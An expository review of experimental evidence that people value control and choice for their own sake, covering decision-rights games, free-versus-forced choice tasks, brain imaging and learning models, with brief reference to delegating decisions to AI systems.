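# Empirical evidence that people intrinsically value control and choice

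## What it means to value control for its own sake

The intrinsic value of control is what deciding for oneself is worth to a person beyond any better results it brings. Its instrumental value comes from leading to better expected outcomes. For example, someone who picks her own dinner usually gets something closer to her taste than if a stranger had picked. Nobody doubts the instrumental value. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have run experiments to try to find out whether the intrinsic value exists and how large it is.

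Whether people value control for its own sake matters in practice now that they can hand decisions to AI systems, such as which flat to choose or how to reply to a difficult relative. Someone who cares only about results loses nothing by doing this if the AI decides better than she does. If she also values making the decision herself, she gives something up. Her request doesn't show how much, and she may not know either.

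Philosophers argued that control is valuable in itself long before experimenters studied the idea. John Stuart Mill counted liberty among the elements of wellbeing, and Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum later argued that a good life depends on a person's freedom to choose as well as on what she ends up with. In psychology, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory treats autonomy as a basic human need. Economists mostly treated the right to decide as a means of getting preferred outcomes. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, were among the first to develop a laboratory method for measuring how much people value that right beyond the outcomes it helps them get.

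### Options, choices, rights, influence and power

The everyday word "control" covers several things that an experimenter has to distinguish. For example, suppose an employee's firm offers a pension plan with three funds. The funds are her options. She makes the choice if she selects a fund herself. She holds the decision right, meaning the authority to choose, even if she never uses it and her money stays where it was. She has control, meaning influence over the result, if her selection changes her retirement income. If the three funds hold the same shares under different names, she has no control, though she may well believe she does. If she sits on the committee that picks one fund for all four hundred staff, she has power over other people's outcomes as well as a say in her own.

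People often have one of these without the others. A voter in a national election makes a choice but has almost no influence. A manager who could overrule her deputy but never does has a right she doesn't use. Below, the principal is the person who has the right to make a decision and may pass it on, and the delegate is whoever or whatever then decides in her place, such as a colleague, an algorithm or a coin.

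Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, point out that picking an action is not enough for freedom. By their counterfactual test, a principal has freedom only if she would have acted differently, and got a different result, had she wanted something else. In other words, her own preferences must cause her outcome. She has power if her preferences cause somebody else's outcome, and she suffers what they call interference if somebody else's preferences cause hers.

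They give the example of a firm where two people have two decisions to make, each of which affects both people. If one person makes both decisions, that person has freedom and power and faces no interference, while the other faces interference and has neither freedom nor power. If each makes one decision, both have some freedom and some power, and both face some interference. Transferring a single decision right therefore changes all three, and a person who fights to keep it could want freedom, power or protection from interference. The motive isn't always admirable. In the 2013 working-paper version of their study, Bartling and colleagues quote Adam Smith's lectures of the 1760s, in which he argued that a democracy of slaveholders would never abolish slavery, because the masters loved domination too much to bargain with people they looked down on.

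Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), study a narrower concept they call choice autonomy, the desire to make decisions about one's own outcomes rather than have another person make them, independently of any instrumental gain. This concept excludes power over others. It is also the closest to what people give up when they ask a machine to run part of their lives.

### Splitting the value in two

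Freundt and colleagues divide the gain from keeping a choice into an instrumental benefit, $B$, and an intrinsic term, $d$. Let $U(x)$ be what an option $x$ is worth to the principal going by results alone, and let $\pi(x)$ be the probability, as she sees it, that the delegate would pick $x$. Then

$$B = \max_x U(x) - \sum_x \pi(x)\,U(x),$$

which is the worth of her favourite option minus the average worth of what she expects the delegate to pick. The term $d$ is whatever deciding for herself adds on top of that, or takes away, since $d$ can be negative. If keeping the choice costs a price $p$, she keeps it when

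$$B + d > p.$$

(This is the simple version, in which the price just comes off the total and $d$ is the same whatever she picks. In their general version neither has to hold. A holiday that somebody planned herself may feel different from the identical holiday planned by her sister, and then the intrinsic part depends on the option as well.)

Suppose a diner values the fish at 8 and the stew at 4, and thinks a friend ordering for her would choose the fish three times out of four. Letting the friend order is worth 7 to her, 1 less than ordering the fish herself, so $B$ is 1. Her willingness to pay, the most she would pay to order for herself, equals $B + d$. If it is 1.50, $d$ is 0.50. If it is 0.20, $d$ is −0.80. In that case she would still pay to choose, even though, results aside, she would rather have somebody order for her. Inferring the intrinsic value $d$ from the payment therefore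 requires knowing $B$.

One way to isolate $d$ is to make $B$ zero. If the principal values all the options equally, her own pick is worth no more to her than the delegate's. A person who cares only about results will then delegate if keeping the choice costs her anything, and keep it if she is paid anything to do so. Whatever a person is still willing to pay to keep the choice is $d$. Freundt and colleagues constructed a pair of equally valued options for each participant and found that $d$ was positive on average but negative for a sizeable minority.

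Meemann (2023), in *On the economic value of decision rights*, makes the same distinction. She measures instrumental value as the difference between the most preferred option and the "expected or default option". The value of a decision right therefore depends on what would happen without it, which could be a stranger's choice, a coin toss or a standing rule.

The same goes for $d$, because $d$ is a difference. Freundt and colleagues set the intrinsic value of delegating to zero by convention and measure the value of choosing relative to that. A positive $d$ may mean that the principal enjoys choosing, or equally that she doesn't care about choosing but resents having someone else decide for her. Both kinds of principal would pay the same amount in the experiment, but only the resentful one has a reason to mind delegating less when the delegate isn't a person.

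Researchers who tried to separate the motives for valuing control disagree. Neri and Rommeswinkel had participants bid in an auction for a decision right, and varied how much freedom, power and protection from interference came with it. They found strong evidence for a dislike of interference and only weak evidence for a love of freedom or power. Depending on the specification, the dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56 to 77% of participants. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, ran treatments in France and Japan to distinguish between self-reliance, power and independence from others, and in both countries self-reliance was the only significant motive. Meemann also found mainly a wish for self-determination, and a dislike of interference appeared only when participants stood to lose money. The designs differ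 enough that each result could be right for its own setting. For now, it seems safest to read $d$ only as "prefers deciding to having this delegate decide".

### When keeping a decision costs money

In the formula above, $B$ is never negative, because the principal and the delegate choose from the same menu and the principal knows her own preferences best. But many real delegates are better at the task than the principal, which is usually why people consider delegating to them. In those cases $B$ is negative, and a person who keeps the decision appears to accept a worse outcome in exchange for control.

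Suppose a correct answer wins a prize of 10 and a wrong one wins nothing. The principal answers correctly 60% of the time and the delegate 70%. Her own attempt is worth 6 in expectation and his is worth 7, so she gives up 1 in expectation by keeping the decision. Risk aversion can't explain that choice, because both options pay either 10 or nothing, and a higher chance of winning is better whatever her attitude to risk.

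If she knows these chances and still keeps the decision, she values control itself at more than 1. Economists use the term "control premium" for the expected earnings a person gives up to keep control, beyond what her own beliefs about success can explain. But she may not believe those chances. If she puts her own chance of success at 75%, she expects 7.50 from deciding herself and 7 from delegating, so she would keep the decision even if she cared only about money. She still loses 1 on average, but the cause is a mistaken belief, and her choice is compatible with no taste for control or even a mild distaste for it. The table also includes a principal who is right about herself and wrong about the delegate.

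| Her belief about her own chance | Her belief about the delegate's chance | $B$ as she sees it | What keeping the decision, free of charge, shows about $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | −1 | $d$ is above 1 |
| 75% | 70% | +0.50 | $d$ is above −0.50 |
| 60% | 50% | +1 | $d$ is above −1 |

An observer who records only choices and earnings cannot tell the rows apart, because in each one the person kept the decision and lost 1 by doing so.

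### Rival explanations

This problem is worse for evidence from ordinary life. Entrepreneurs and scientists accept lower earnings than they could get elsewhere, and some economists attribute the gap to a taste for autonomy. Freundt and colleagues object that this taste is inferred from whatever part of the gap other factors don't explain, which also includes the effects of anything the researcher measured badly or forgot to measure. Questionnaires have a related weakness, since a person asked how much she cares about free choice is likely to think of occasions when choosing got her something she wanted.

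This is why researchers run experiments, and it explains much of the experiments' elaborate design. When a principal keeps a decision she could have delegated, an experimenter who wants to attribute this to an intrinsic value of control has to deal with at least the following.

- Overconfidence, as with the principal who puts her 60% chance at 75%. The experimenter can ask participants for their beliefs and correct for them, or use a task in which skill plays no part.
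- Distrust of the delegate. She may think him lazy, or incompetent, or out for himself. Paying him a fixed sum whatever he picks removes his reason to cheat her, though she may still doubt his judgement.
- Uncertainty about what the delegate will do. Many people dislike odds that they can't put a number on (ambiguity aversion, in the economists' term), and a stranger's pick is a good example of such odds. If every option is equally good to her, this stops mattering, because she gets the same value whichever one he takes.
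- Curiosity. She may press the button because pressing it is more interesting than watching, or because she wants to learn how the task works. That is a benefit of choosing, but it would fade once she had seen enough.
- Keeping options open. A principal who hasn't made up her mind may hold on to the decision to buy time. In the experiment by Freundt and colleagues she had no need to buy any, as participants could think for as long as they liked before saying whether to delegate.
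- Dislike of randomness. If she can't predict the delegate, he is for her purposes a coin toss, and she may object to tossing coins over her own outcomes whoever does the tossing.
- Confusion. Participants misread instructions and click carelessly. If the only prices on offer are positive, somebody who answers at random will look as though she values control. Freundt and colleagues also offered bonuses for choosing, so that random answers would pull in both directions, and they scored each participant on how consistent her choices were.

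Bartling and colleagues had more alternative explanations to rule out, because the decision in their experiment also determined what the delegate earned. A principal might delegate the decision out of generosity or keep it out of envy. Her attitude to risk also mattered, since keeping and delegating could lead to different payoffs with different probabilities.

Some explanations on the list weaken the case for an intrinsic value of control more than others. Overconfidence and distrust are beliefs, so if they explain the behaviour, people should give up control once they have the true figures, and the behaviour is not evidence of an intrinsic value. Dislike of randomness is harder to classify because it is a preference about how an outcome comes about, and is arguably part of what people mean when they say they want to decide for themselves. Freundt and colleagues concede that they cannot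 tell from their experiment which of the two drives behaviour.

### Choices and reflective attitudes

Even a clean measurement of $d$ only captures what someone did on one occasion. This can differ from her reflective attitude, which is the attitude she would hold after considering the relevant facts, costs and alternatives. The simplest case is a principal who overrates her own chances, since learning her actual chances would presumably change her mind.

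A less obvious gap is that the experiments don't measure whether people want to be offered the option of delegating a choice in the first place. A person who pays to keep a choice shows only what she prefers once she has that option. Freundt and colleagues, drawing on work by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Dmitry Taubinsky, note that she might have been better off if nobody had made the offer and another person had simply chosen for her. Once she has the offer, turning it down may be a way of feeling competent.

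Her answer also concerns only one decision beyond those she already makes. Freundt and colleagues raise the possibility that autonomy, like other goods, is worth less at the margin the more of it a person has. Someone who already makes many decisions each day might pay almost nothing to choose between two lotteries, yet still be appalled, on reflection, at the thought of letting others make most of the decisions in her life.

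## Free choice against forced choice, in behaviour and in the brain

The simplest experiments on the intrinsic value of choosing offer two routes to the same reward. The participant picks between two options on the free route, but must take the option that the experimenter or a computer picks for her on the forced route. If both routes are equally rewarding, $B$ is zero, so a participant who keeps taking the free route has a positive $d$.

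Psychologists call this a two-stage task, because the participant chooses a route and then takes an option. Much of the early work was on animals, with food or fluid as the reward. Catania and Sagvolden reported in 1980 that pigeons preferred the free route, and Suzuki reported the same of monkeys in 1999. Bown, Read and Summers found the preference in people in 2003, using hypothetical outcomes. Ly, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in their review, *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, that animals and people preferred the free route even when it took more effort and led to no better outcome.

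The animal results are useful because a pigeon's preference for choice can't be explained by beliefs about autonomy or a wish to please the experimenter. But an animal also has a practical reason to keep two sources of food open, since either could run out. Experimenters can rule out this reason with people by telling them that the payoffs will stay the same, which they can't do with a pigeon.

### What people give up for a free choice

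Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, compared free and forced choice in people. Participants began each trial by choosing between two coloured squares, one free and one forced. The free square led to two abstract images, and participants picked one. The forced square also led to two images, but a grey mark showed which one the computer had picked, and the key for the other did nothing. Both routes therefore took the same number of key presses. Participants saw a large green euro sign when they won. Before the test, they practised both routes equally often so they could learn how often each image paid, and the experimenters told them that these chances would not change.

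The first experiment had 58 participants, ten of whom did a version with four reward levels instead of three. The better free image was exactly as good as the forced one. In the second experiment, which had 36 new participants, the forced image got better from block to block while the free images stayed the same.

| Experiment | Better free image wins | Worse free image wins | Forced image wins | Trials on which participants took the free route |
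|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| First | 75% | 25% | 75% | 62% |
| First | 100% | 0% | 100% | 66% |
| Second | 75% | 25% | 75% | 68% |
| Second | 75% | 25% | 85% | 49% |
| Second | 75% | 25% | 95% | 39% |

The block with certain rewards is the most informative part of the first experiment. In this block, the free route offered one image that always won and one that never did, while the forced route always won. Participants took the free route on two trials out of three, even though choosing could only introduce mistakes. They occasionally picked the losing image, so they won 98.9% of the time on the free route, compared with 100% on the forced one.

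Curiosity doesn't easily explain this preference, because by then there was nothing left to find out. The preference was present from the start of the test and didn't fade. The effect of choosing on people's tastes doesn't easily explain it either. Sharot and colleagues (2009), in *How choice reveals and shapes expected hedonic outcome*, discuss evidence that people like an option less after rejecting it, as do monkeys choosing between M&Ms they had previously valued equally. But this change seems to happen only when the options are close in value, unlike a sure win and a sure loss.

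Munuera and colleagues also considered a statistical bias. A learner who judges a route by its best-looking option tends to overrate the route, because the higher of two noisy estimates is usually a bit too high. This bias should disappear when rewards are certain, because the estimates are no longer noisy.

The design also helps separate a preference for choosing from a dislike of randomness, which Freundt and colleagues could not do in their experiment. In these two experiments the computer picked the same image every time, so participants knew exactly what they would get on the forced route. Most still preferred the free-choice route.

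The second experiment put a price on the preference. From the fitted curve, Munuera and colleagues estimated that the average participant was indifferent between the routes when the forced image won 88% of the time, against 75% for the better free image. That makes the forced route 17% more rewarding at the point where people stopped minding which one they took. (The raw average had already dropped to 49% when the forced image won 85% of the time, so the price is perhaps best read as 10 to 13 wins in every hundred.)

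Wrong beliefs don't seem to explain this. When participants estimated after each block how often each image had paid, they put the better free image at 70% to 73%, close to the true 75%. Their estimates were no more distorted for free images than for forced ones. In this respect they resemble the principal who keeps the decision despite knowing both chances, rather than the one who overrates herself.

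Even when the forced image won 95% of the time, 32 of the 36 participants took the free route at least once. This is weaker evidence of a persistent desire for choice than Munuera and colleagues suggest, because people who face the same gamble dozens of times often vary their picks, even when one option is plainly better. The indifference point is more reliable evidence, because random picks pull every average towards 50% but leave the indifference point roughly where it was.

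The bigger weakness is that individual wins paid no real money. Participants got 40 euros however many euro signs they won, although the experimenters had told them that 10 of the 40 depended on doing the trials correctly, and most said that this motivated them. So the 10 to 13 lost wins are not a control premium in the economists' sense. Munuera and colleagues accept that if every win had paid real money, a large enough payoff might have abolished the preference for most or even all people.

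### Fear of picking the wrong one

In the first experiment, most participants took the free route more often as rewards became more certain, but a minority took it less often, so the average changed little.

Munuera and colleagues explained the minority with a model in which a person values the free route partly by its worst option. In simplified form,

$$V_{\text{free}} = \beta\, q_{\text{best}} + (1-\beta)\, q_{\text{worst}} + b,$$

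where the $q$'s are the chances of winning with each image, $\beta$ is the weight on the better one, and $b$ is a bonus for having chosen freely. Someone with $\beta = 1$ ignores the worse image completely. The bonus plays much the same role as $d$.

Suppose a participant has $\beta = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$. When every image wins half the time, the free route is worth 0.6 to her and the forced route 0.5, so she prefers to choose. In the 75% block, both routes are worth 0.75. When the good image always wins and the bad one never does, the free route is worth 0.9 and the forced route 1, so she lets the computer decide. She switches because the worst outcome of choosing has become worse, even though her taste for choosing hasn't changed.

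The pessimistic version best fitted 16 of the 58 participants (28%), and for 14 of those 16 the model still needed the bonus to account for their behaviour. The bonus also appeared in the best model for 33 of the 41 participants who preferred the free route overall. Oddly, the most pessimistic participants were guarding against a mistake, picking the losing image, that they rarely or never made during the test.

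This complicates the reading of anyone who hands over a decision. She may dislike choosing, or she may like it and worry about choosing badly, and these call for different remedies. (Other evidence that people sometimes avoid choosing comes later.)

### Choosing without much control

In another task, the same 36 people pressed a key to pick an image, but the computer sometimes gave them the one they had rejected instead. The swap rate was 0% in one block, 15% in another and 30% in a third, and it was the same on both routes. Every image won 75% of the time, so neither the participants' choices nor the swaps affected the chance of winning.

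Participants took the free route 69% of the time with no swaps and about 64% of the time with the most swaps, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. If people wanted a choice because of the influence it gave them, the drop should have been much larger. The 69% is almost identical to the 68% from the task in which the computer always picked the same forced image. In this task, the computer picked the forced image at random, which made the forced route more varied than the free one, so a taste for variety can't explain why people preferred the free route.

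The more common the swaps were, the less often participants returned to the free route after a forced trial, though they were just as likely to stay on it once there. After an ordinary trial on the free route, they tended to stay with an image that had won and were more willing to leave one that had lost, but after a swap they tended to repeat their original pick whether or not they had won.

Munuera and colleagues suggest that participants were trying to hold on to a sense of control that the swaps threatened. It seems at least as likely that participants treated a swapped trial as uninformative about their own pick, and so carried on as before. Either way, they still preferred to choose despite a good deal of interference with the results of their choices.

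### Choosing in the scanner

Behaviour in these tasks shows which route people take but not whether they like having a choice. Leotti and Delgado (2011), in *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, investigated that question with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. A cue at the start of each trial told participants whether they would choose between two keys or have to accept the key the computer had selected. The two keys paid off equally, so choosing could not raise their winnings.

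Participants said they liked the choice cue more than the no-choice cue. Leotti and Delgado also found that anticipating a choice increased activity in a network linking the cortex with the striatum, a deep brain structure that responds when people expect rewards such as food or money. They concluded that the opportunity to choose is itself rewarding.

Leotti and Delgado (2014), in *The Value of Exercising Control Over Monetary Gains and Losses*, repeated the comparison with trials that could bring gains and trials that could bring losses. For gains, participants again liked the choice cue better, and activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, rose with it. For losses, the cues did not differ on average, but participants varied in how much they liked having a choice, and this variation correlated with differences in their brain activity.

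Ly and colleagues, including Delgado, later described the loss result as a preference for choice, but the average doesn't support that. If control were good in itself, people should want it at least as much when they stand to lose something. Regret may explain why they didn't, since a loss feels worse to someone who picked the losing key herself. That would make choosing less appealing overall, even if people still valued it for its own sake.

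The 2011 task also didn't cleanly separate brain activity at the cue from activity when the reward arrived. To fix this, Romaniuk, Sandu and colleagues (2019), in *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning*, put variable delays between the selection and the outcome. They scanned 122 healthy people, with a median age of 62. They also gave one card an 80% chance of 100 points and the other a 20% chance, so that there was something to learn. On no-choice trials, the computer copied the participant's own earlier selections, three trials behind, to match the rewards across choice and no-choice trials.

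Afterwards, 93% of participants said they preferred the trials on which they chose. The choice cue produced more activity than the no-choice cue in several brain regions, including the putamen, part of the striatum. That response was weaker in people with more symptoms of depression, though none had a diagnosis.

This looks like a successful replication in a decent-sized sample, but the median participant won only about 62% as many points on no-choice trials as on choice trials. Romaniuk and colleagues adjusted for this difference statistically, but that kind of adjustment works well for variation between people and less well for an advantage that most of them share. Some of the activity at the choice cue may therefore reflect an accurate expectation of more points.

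### The reverse-inference objection

Even with perfectly matched rewards, there is a gap between "the striatum was active" and "people valued the choice". To go from the first to the second is to make what neuroscientists call a reverse inference, from brain activity back to a mental state. Its strength depends on how often the same activity occurs without that state. Writing $A$ for activity in the striatum and $V$ for valuing the cue, Bayes' rule gives

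$$P(V \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid V)\,P(V)}{P(A \mid V)\,P(V) + P(A \mid \text{not } V)\,P(\text{not } V)}.$$

Suppose a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that people do or don't value the choice cue, and that the striatum responds 80% of the time to things people value. If it responds only 10% of the time to things they don't, activity raises her confidence from 50% to 89%. If it responds 40% of the time to things they don't, her confidence rises only to 67%. (These figures are invented. Nobody has agreed ones.)

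The second case may be closer to the truth, because the striatum has several functions. Guitart-Masip and colleagues varied the reward and the need to act independently, and found that striatal activity depended more on the need to act. In Leotti and Delgado's task, participants pressed a key on both kinds of trial. But after a choice cue they could prepare to decide, instead of waiting for instructions as they did after a no-choice cue. Some of the extra activity after choice cues could come from that preparation, or from paying more attention.

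Another imaging study gives further reason for caution. *Self-Choice Emotion Regulation Enhances Stress Reduction* found that the left caudate, another part of the striatum, was more active than in a control condition both when participants chose a way to manage their emotions and when they used one the experimenters had imposed.

Cho, Smith and Delgado (2016), in *Reward Sensitivity Enhances Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Activation during Free Choice*, scanned 33 people while they chose, rather than while they waited to choose. People who take more pleasure in rewards showed a larger response to free choices in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which researchers associate with attention and the control of action. Cho and colleagues had expected this difference in the striatum. The study isn't a direct test of the earlier finding, because participants in the forced trials still picked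 between two cues of the same kind.

*The obedient mind and the volitional brain* reports a more negative result, with no brain area more active when participants chose freely than when they acted under coercion. The task also differed, in that choices affected other people and the free trials came in a separate block, so participants could decide before each trial began.

None of this shows that Leotti and Delgado were wrong. Their case rests on both brain activity and liking ratings, and the two agree. The neural evidence is stronger still when brain activity tracks what people will give up for a choice. Ly and colleagues cite work by Fujiwara and colleagues (2013) in which striatal activity rose with the value of the opportunity to choose. In that kind of study, though, behaviour already provides most of the evidence. If people's bids show that they value having options, the scan adds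 some information about where the brain computes that value, but little about whether people value options.

### Overcounting the wins

Neuroscientists have also studied how a preference for free choice could arise. Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014), in *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice*, proposed that people learn more from a good outcome when they chose the option themselves.

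*A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia* (Niv, Langdon and Radulescu, 2015) describes an experiment that compared free-choice and forced-choice options with identical records. Participants learned about six symbols by choosing between pairs of them. Other trials, mixed in with these, used six different symbols, and a mark showed which symbol of the pair to take. These forced trials exactly replicated the participant's own free choices, so each symbol in the first set had a counterpart in the second with the same history. Participants then chose between each symbol and its counterpart.

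Participants preferred the symbol they had chosen freely to its forced-choice twin, but only for the three symbols that won more often than they lost. For the others there was no clear preference. In older experiments, someone who picked one of two apparently equal options and later rated it higher may have liked it slightly more all along and only found out by having to choose. The twins rule out this explanation because both had been picked the same number of times with the same results.

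The proposed mechanism is easiest to see in a simple learning rule. Let $Q$ be the learner's current estimate of an option's worth and $r$ the reward she gets, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The difference $r - Q$ is the prediction error, meaning how much better or worse things went than she expected. After each trial she updates

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha k\,(r - Q),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast she learns. The factor $k$ is 1, except after a free choice that went better than expected, when it is larger than 1.

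If $\alpha = 0.2$, $k = 1.5$ and both twins start at 0.5, a win raises the forced twin by $0.2 \times 0.5$, to 0.60, and the free twin by $0.3 \times 0.5$, to 0.65. If both then lose, the forced twin falls to 0.48 and the free twin to 0.52, because losses get no extra weight. The freely chosen twin now looks better, although both have one win and one loss.

In the long run, the estimate for an option that wins with probability $p$ settles around the point where the upward and downward moves balance:

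$$Q^{*} = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}.$$

With $k = 1.5$, an option that wins 80% of the time ends up valued as if it won 86% of the time, and one that wins 20% of the time as if it won 27%. This simple rule therefore inflates the value of bad options too, which doesn't match what participants did.

Cockburn and colleagues used a more elaborate model based on the anatomy of the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. In this model, a "go" pathway promotes an action and a "no-go" pathway holds it back. An unexpected reward releases dopamine, which strengthens the go pathway and weakens the no-go pathway. The size of each change also depends on how active the neurons already are. Amplifying each win therefore further strengthens an already strong go pathway for an option that usually wins, but has little effect for an option that usually loses, because its go pathway has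 little activity.

Genetic data offered some support. Participants with one variant of DARPP-32, a gene involved in the brain's response to dopamine, showed the largest preference for freely chosen symbols that won 80% of the time. In other participants, the preference was largest for symbols that won 60% of the time. Simulations could reproduce this difference by changing the balance between the two pathways. Niv and colleagues point out that this links the preference to learning in the basal ganglia but doesn't show what amplifies the wins. They suggest attention as an alternative to dopamine, since people may watch more closely when a reward depends on their own decision than when they are following instructions.

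Later behavioural work is partly consistent with the model. In two experiments in *The influence of reward and loss outcomes after free- and forced-tasks*, a reward had more influence on which task participants chose next if they had chosen the rewarded task themselves. Participants also tended to repeat freely chosen tasks, but this was partly because they had a standing preference for one task over the other, so learning does not fully explain the repetition.

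### Does learning explain the preference away?

If people favour what they chose because they overcount its wins, the preference looks like an error. An investor who wrongly believed that her own shares did better than identical shares in her adviser's portfolio would presumably want to know she was mistaken. On this view, overcounting is, like overconfidence, an explanation that weakens the case that people value choice intrinsically.

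Explaining where a preference came from doesn't have to discredit it. People probably like sweet food because sugar was once a source of scarce calories, and they still like it when they know exactly how many calories it has. Munuera and colleagues suggest a similar history for choice, which may have become appealing because animals that sought it gained more control over their surroundings. That history would count against the preference for choice if the preference still depended on a mistake about payoffs.

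The evidence so far suggests that the preference for free choice doesn't depend entirely on overestimating its rewards. Participants in the experiments by Munuera and colleagues could state the odds fairly accurately and still gave up wins. The simple learning rule also doesn't easily explain their block with certain rewards. When $p$ is 1, $Q^{*}$ is 1 whatever the value of $k$, so overcounting should produce no preference between the two routes, yet participants took the free one 66% of the time. The two-pathway model might explain this better, because the go pathway could keep a trace of the early, unexpected wins. Cockburn and colleagues also measured a preference for things already chosen, whereas Munuera and colleagues measured a preference for getting to choose.

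It may not be possible to tell from choices alone why people prefer to choose freely. Munuera and colleagues note that a fixed bonus for free choices and a higher learning rate for wins after free choices produce much the same behaviour. The bonus would suggest that people enjoy choosing, and the higher learning rate that their learning is biased, but the data from most tasks fit both explanations.

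Shoval, Karsh and Eitam (2022), in *Choosing to choose or not*, tried to learn more by asking people how the tasks felt. They were testing a broader learning explanation, in which choosing is attractive because it has usually brought people what they wanted over their lifetimes. If that were the only reason, a few minutes in a laboratory should not change how attractive choosing is. Participants opened boxes containing points, 50 times by their own choice and 50 times as the computer directed. They were not told that the sequence of points was identical in the two halves. They then said whether they would like to choose for themselves or follow the computer in a third part.

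In the first two experiments, about 83% of participants wanted to choose for themselves. Participants didn't think choosing had won them more points, but they rated it as more enjoyable, by about 1.5 on a nine-point scale in the first experiment and by more than 2 in the second. The difference in enjoyment predicted their decision, but the difference in points they thought they had won did not. When Shoval and colleagues described the task to other people without letting them try it, about 73% wanted to choose. The researchers attribute the gap to the experience of choosing, but most of the people who only read about the task took part online and for a different prize, which could explain some of it.

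In a further experiment, meant to spoil the experience of choosing, participants had to remember the previous trial's points while they opened the boxes. This cut the share who wanted to choose to 68%. Among those who also had to choose as randomly as possible, the share was only 45%. So people apparently have to consult their own preferences, not just press the key of their choice, to get anything out of choosing. However, choosing at random also made the memory task harder, and each group had only about 40 people.

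Most of these figures come from a question with two possible answers, so even people who are indifferent have to state a preference. In one experiment with 44 people, Shoval and colleagues allowed a third answer, that it made no difference who chose. Only 23 people, about half, wanted to choose for themselves, even though choosing carried no penalty. Seventeen said it made no difference, and four wanted the computer to choose. Those 17 had still opened a box of their own choosing on 69% of the earlier trials, so they may have had a mild preference that they didn't report.

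## Keeping a decision right at a cost: the Bartling, Fehr and Herz delegation game

In the tasks above, participants mostly chose between images, keys and boxes, and their choices didn't affect anyone else's earnings. At work, by contrast, a manager who hands a project to her deputy changes what both of them earn and how hard each of them works. She may also keep projects that she would profit from handing over, which economists call under-delegation.

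In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening reported an experiment in which principals under-delegated. As Meemann recounts, a significant number of principals kept the right to select a risky project even though delegating it would have maximised their expected earnings. Bartling and colleagues add that this happened even when the principal and the delegate wanted much the same thing.

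Principals held on to the decision right especially after rounds in which a delegate had overruled them, so Meemann thinks they were most likely avoiding regret rather than showing a taste for control. To measure a taste for control directly, Bartling and colleagues needed a game in which a principal's regret, suspicion or attitude to risk could not be mistaken for it.

### The least effort she would accept

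In the game, whoever holds the decision right chooses one of two projects and an effort level from 0 to 100. One project pays the principal more and the other pays the delegate more. The effort level sets the percentage chance that the project succeeds and costs points, which only the decision-maker pays. Because effort involves no actual work, overconfidence about one's own skill plays no role.

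Participants played ten versions of the game, each with a new partner. In Game 1, a successful project pays 220 points to the person it favours and 190 to the other, and a failed one pays each of them 100. An effort of $e$ costs $0.01e^2$ points, so an effort of 60 costs 36.

The principal states the lowest effort at which she would let the delegate decide, while he separately commits to the effort he would make. He gets the right to decide if his effort is at least as high as her minimum. Neither sees the other's number beforehand, and nobody learns any results until the end of the experiment, so principals cannot come to resent delegates who overruled them.

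This procedure gives the principal a reason to state her true minimum. Suppose she is willing to delegate at any effort of 40 or more. If she demands 60 and the agent has committed to 50, she keeps a decision she would rather have delegated. If she demands 20 and he has committed to 30, she delegates one she would rather have kept. Demanding more can't make him work harder, because he never sees her demand. She therefore does best by demanding 40, whether she thinks he is lazy or diligent.

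### Two lotteries she should value equally

This principal is therefore indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it at an effort of exactly 40. Both options amount to lotteries over points, which Bartling and colleagues call the control lottery and the delegation lottery.

A principal in Game 1 who cares only about her own expected points does best with an effort of 60. If she keeps the decision, she gets 184 points with a 60% chance and 64 with a 40% chance, after subtracting the cost of her effort, for an average of 136. If the delegate decides with an effort of 40, she gets 190 points with a 40% chance and 100 with a 60% chance, which also averages 136. The two lotteries have the same value to her, so 40 is the right effort to demand from the delegate.

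Another principal might also make an effort of 60 but delegate only if the delegate's effort is at least 60. Her control lottery is still worth 136 points, but at that minimum her delegation lottery pays 190 points with a 60% chance and 100 with a 40% chance, an average of 154. Her choice of minimum implies that she is indifferent between the two lotteries, even though delegating is worth 18 points more on average. If the minimum reflects her true preferences, something about keeping the decision must be worth 18 points to her.

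In the notation used earlier, $B$ is −18 for this principal at her point of indifference, where $B + d = 0$. The intrinsic value of the decision right is therefore

$$d = CE(\text{delegation lottery}) - CE(\text{control lottery}),$$

where $CE$ is the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that she finds exactly as good as the lottery.

Principals don't all value a lottery at its average payoff, so Bartling and colleagues asked them for their certainty equivalents in a second part of the experiment. Each participant valued 20 lotteries in random order, a control lottery and a delegation lottery from each of the ten games. The experimenters presented them as ordinary gambles with no decision right attached, and didn't tell participants that the lotteries came from their own earlier decisions or which ones belonged together.

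Participants again had a reason to answer honestly. After a participant named the smallest sure sum she would accept instead of a lottery, the computer drew a sum at random. She received the drawn sum if it was at least as high as the one she named, and otherwise she played the lottery.

### How large the premium was

Bartling and colleagues ran three sessions with 104 people, mostly students in Zurich, and two control sessions with another 68. Each game paired one principal with one delegate, so about half of these people provided the relevant measurements.

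On average, principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries. Ferreira and colleagues later calculated from the same data that the average gap was 27 points, or about 1.60 Swiss francs at the experiment's exchange rate. Bartling and colleagues report that the large majority of principals placed a positive intrinsic value on decision rights. Principals who valued the right highly in one game tended to do so in the others.

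The result has replicated well. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *A Note on Team vs Individual Decision-Making*, repeated the experiment with 60 individual principals in Cologne and found a premium of 17.0%. In the French and Japanese experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, the average premium ranged from 13% to 25%, depending on the country and the type of delegate, and 89% of principals had a positive premium.

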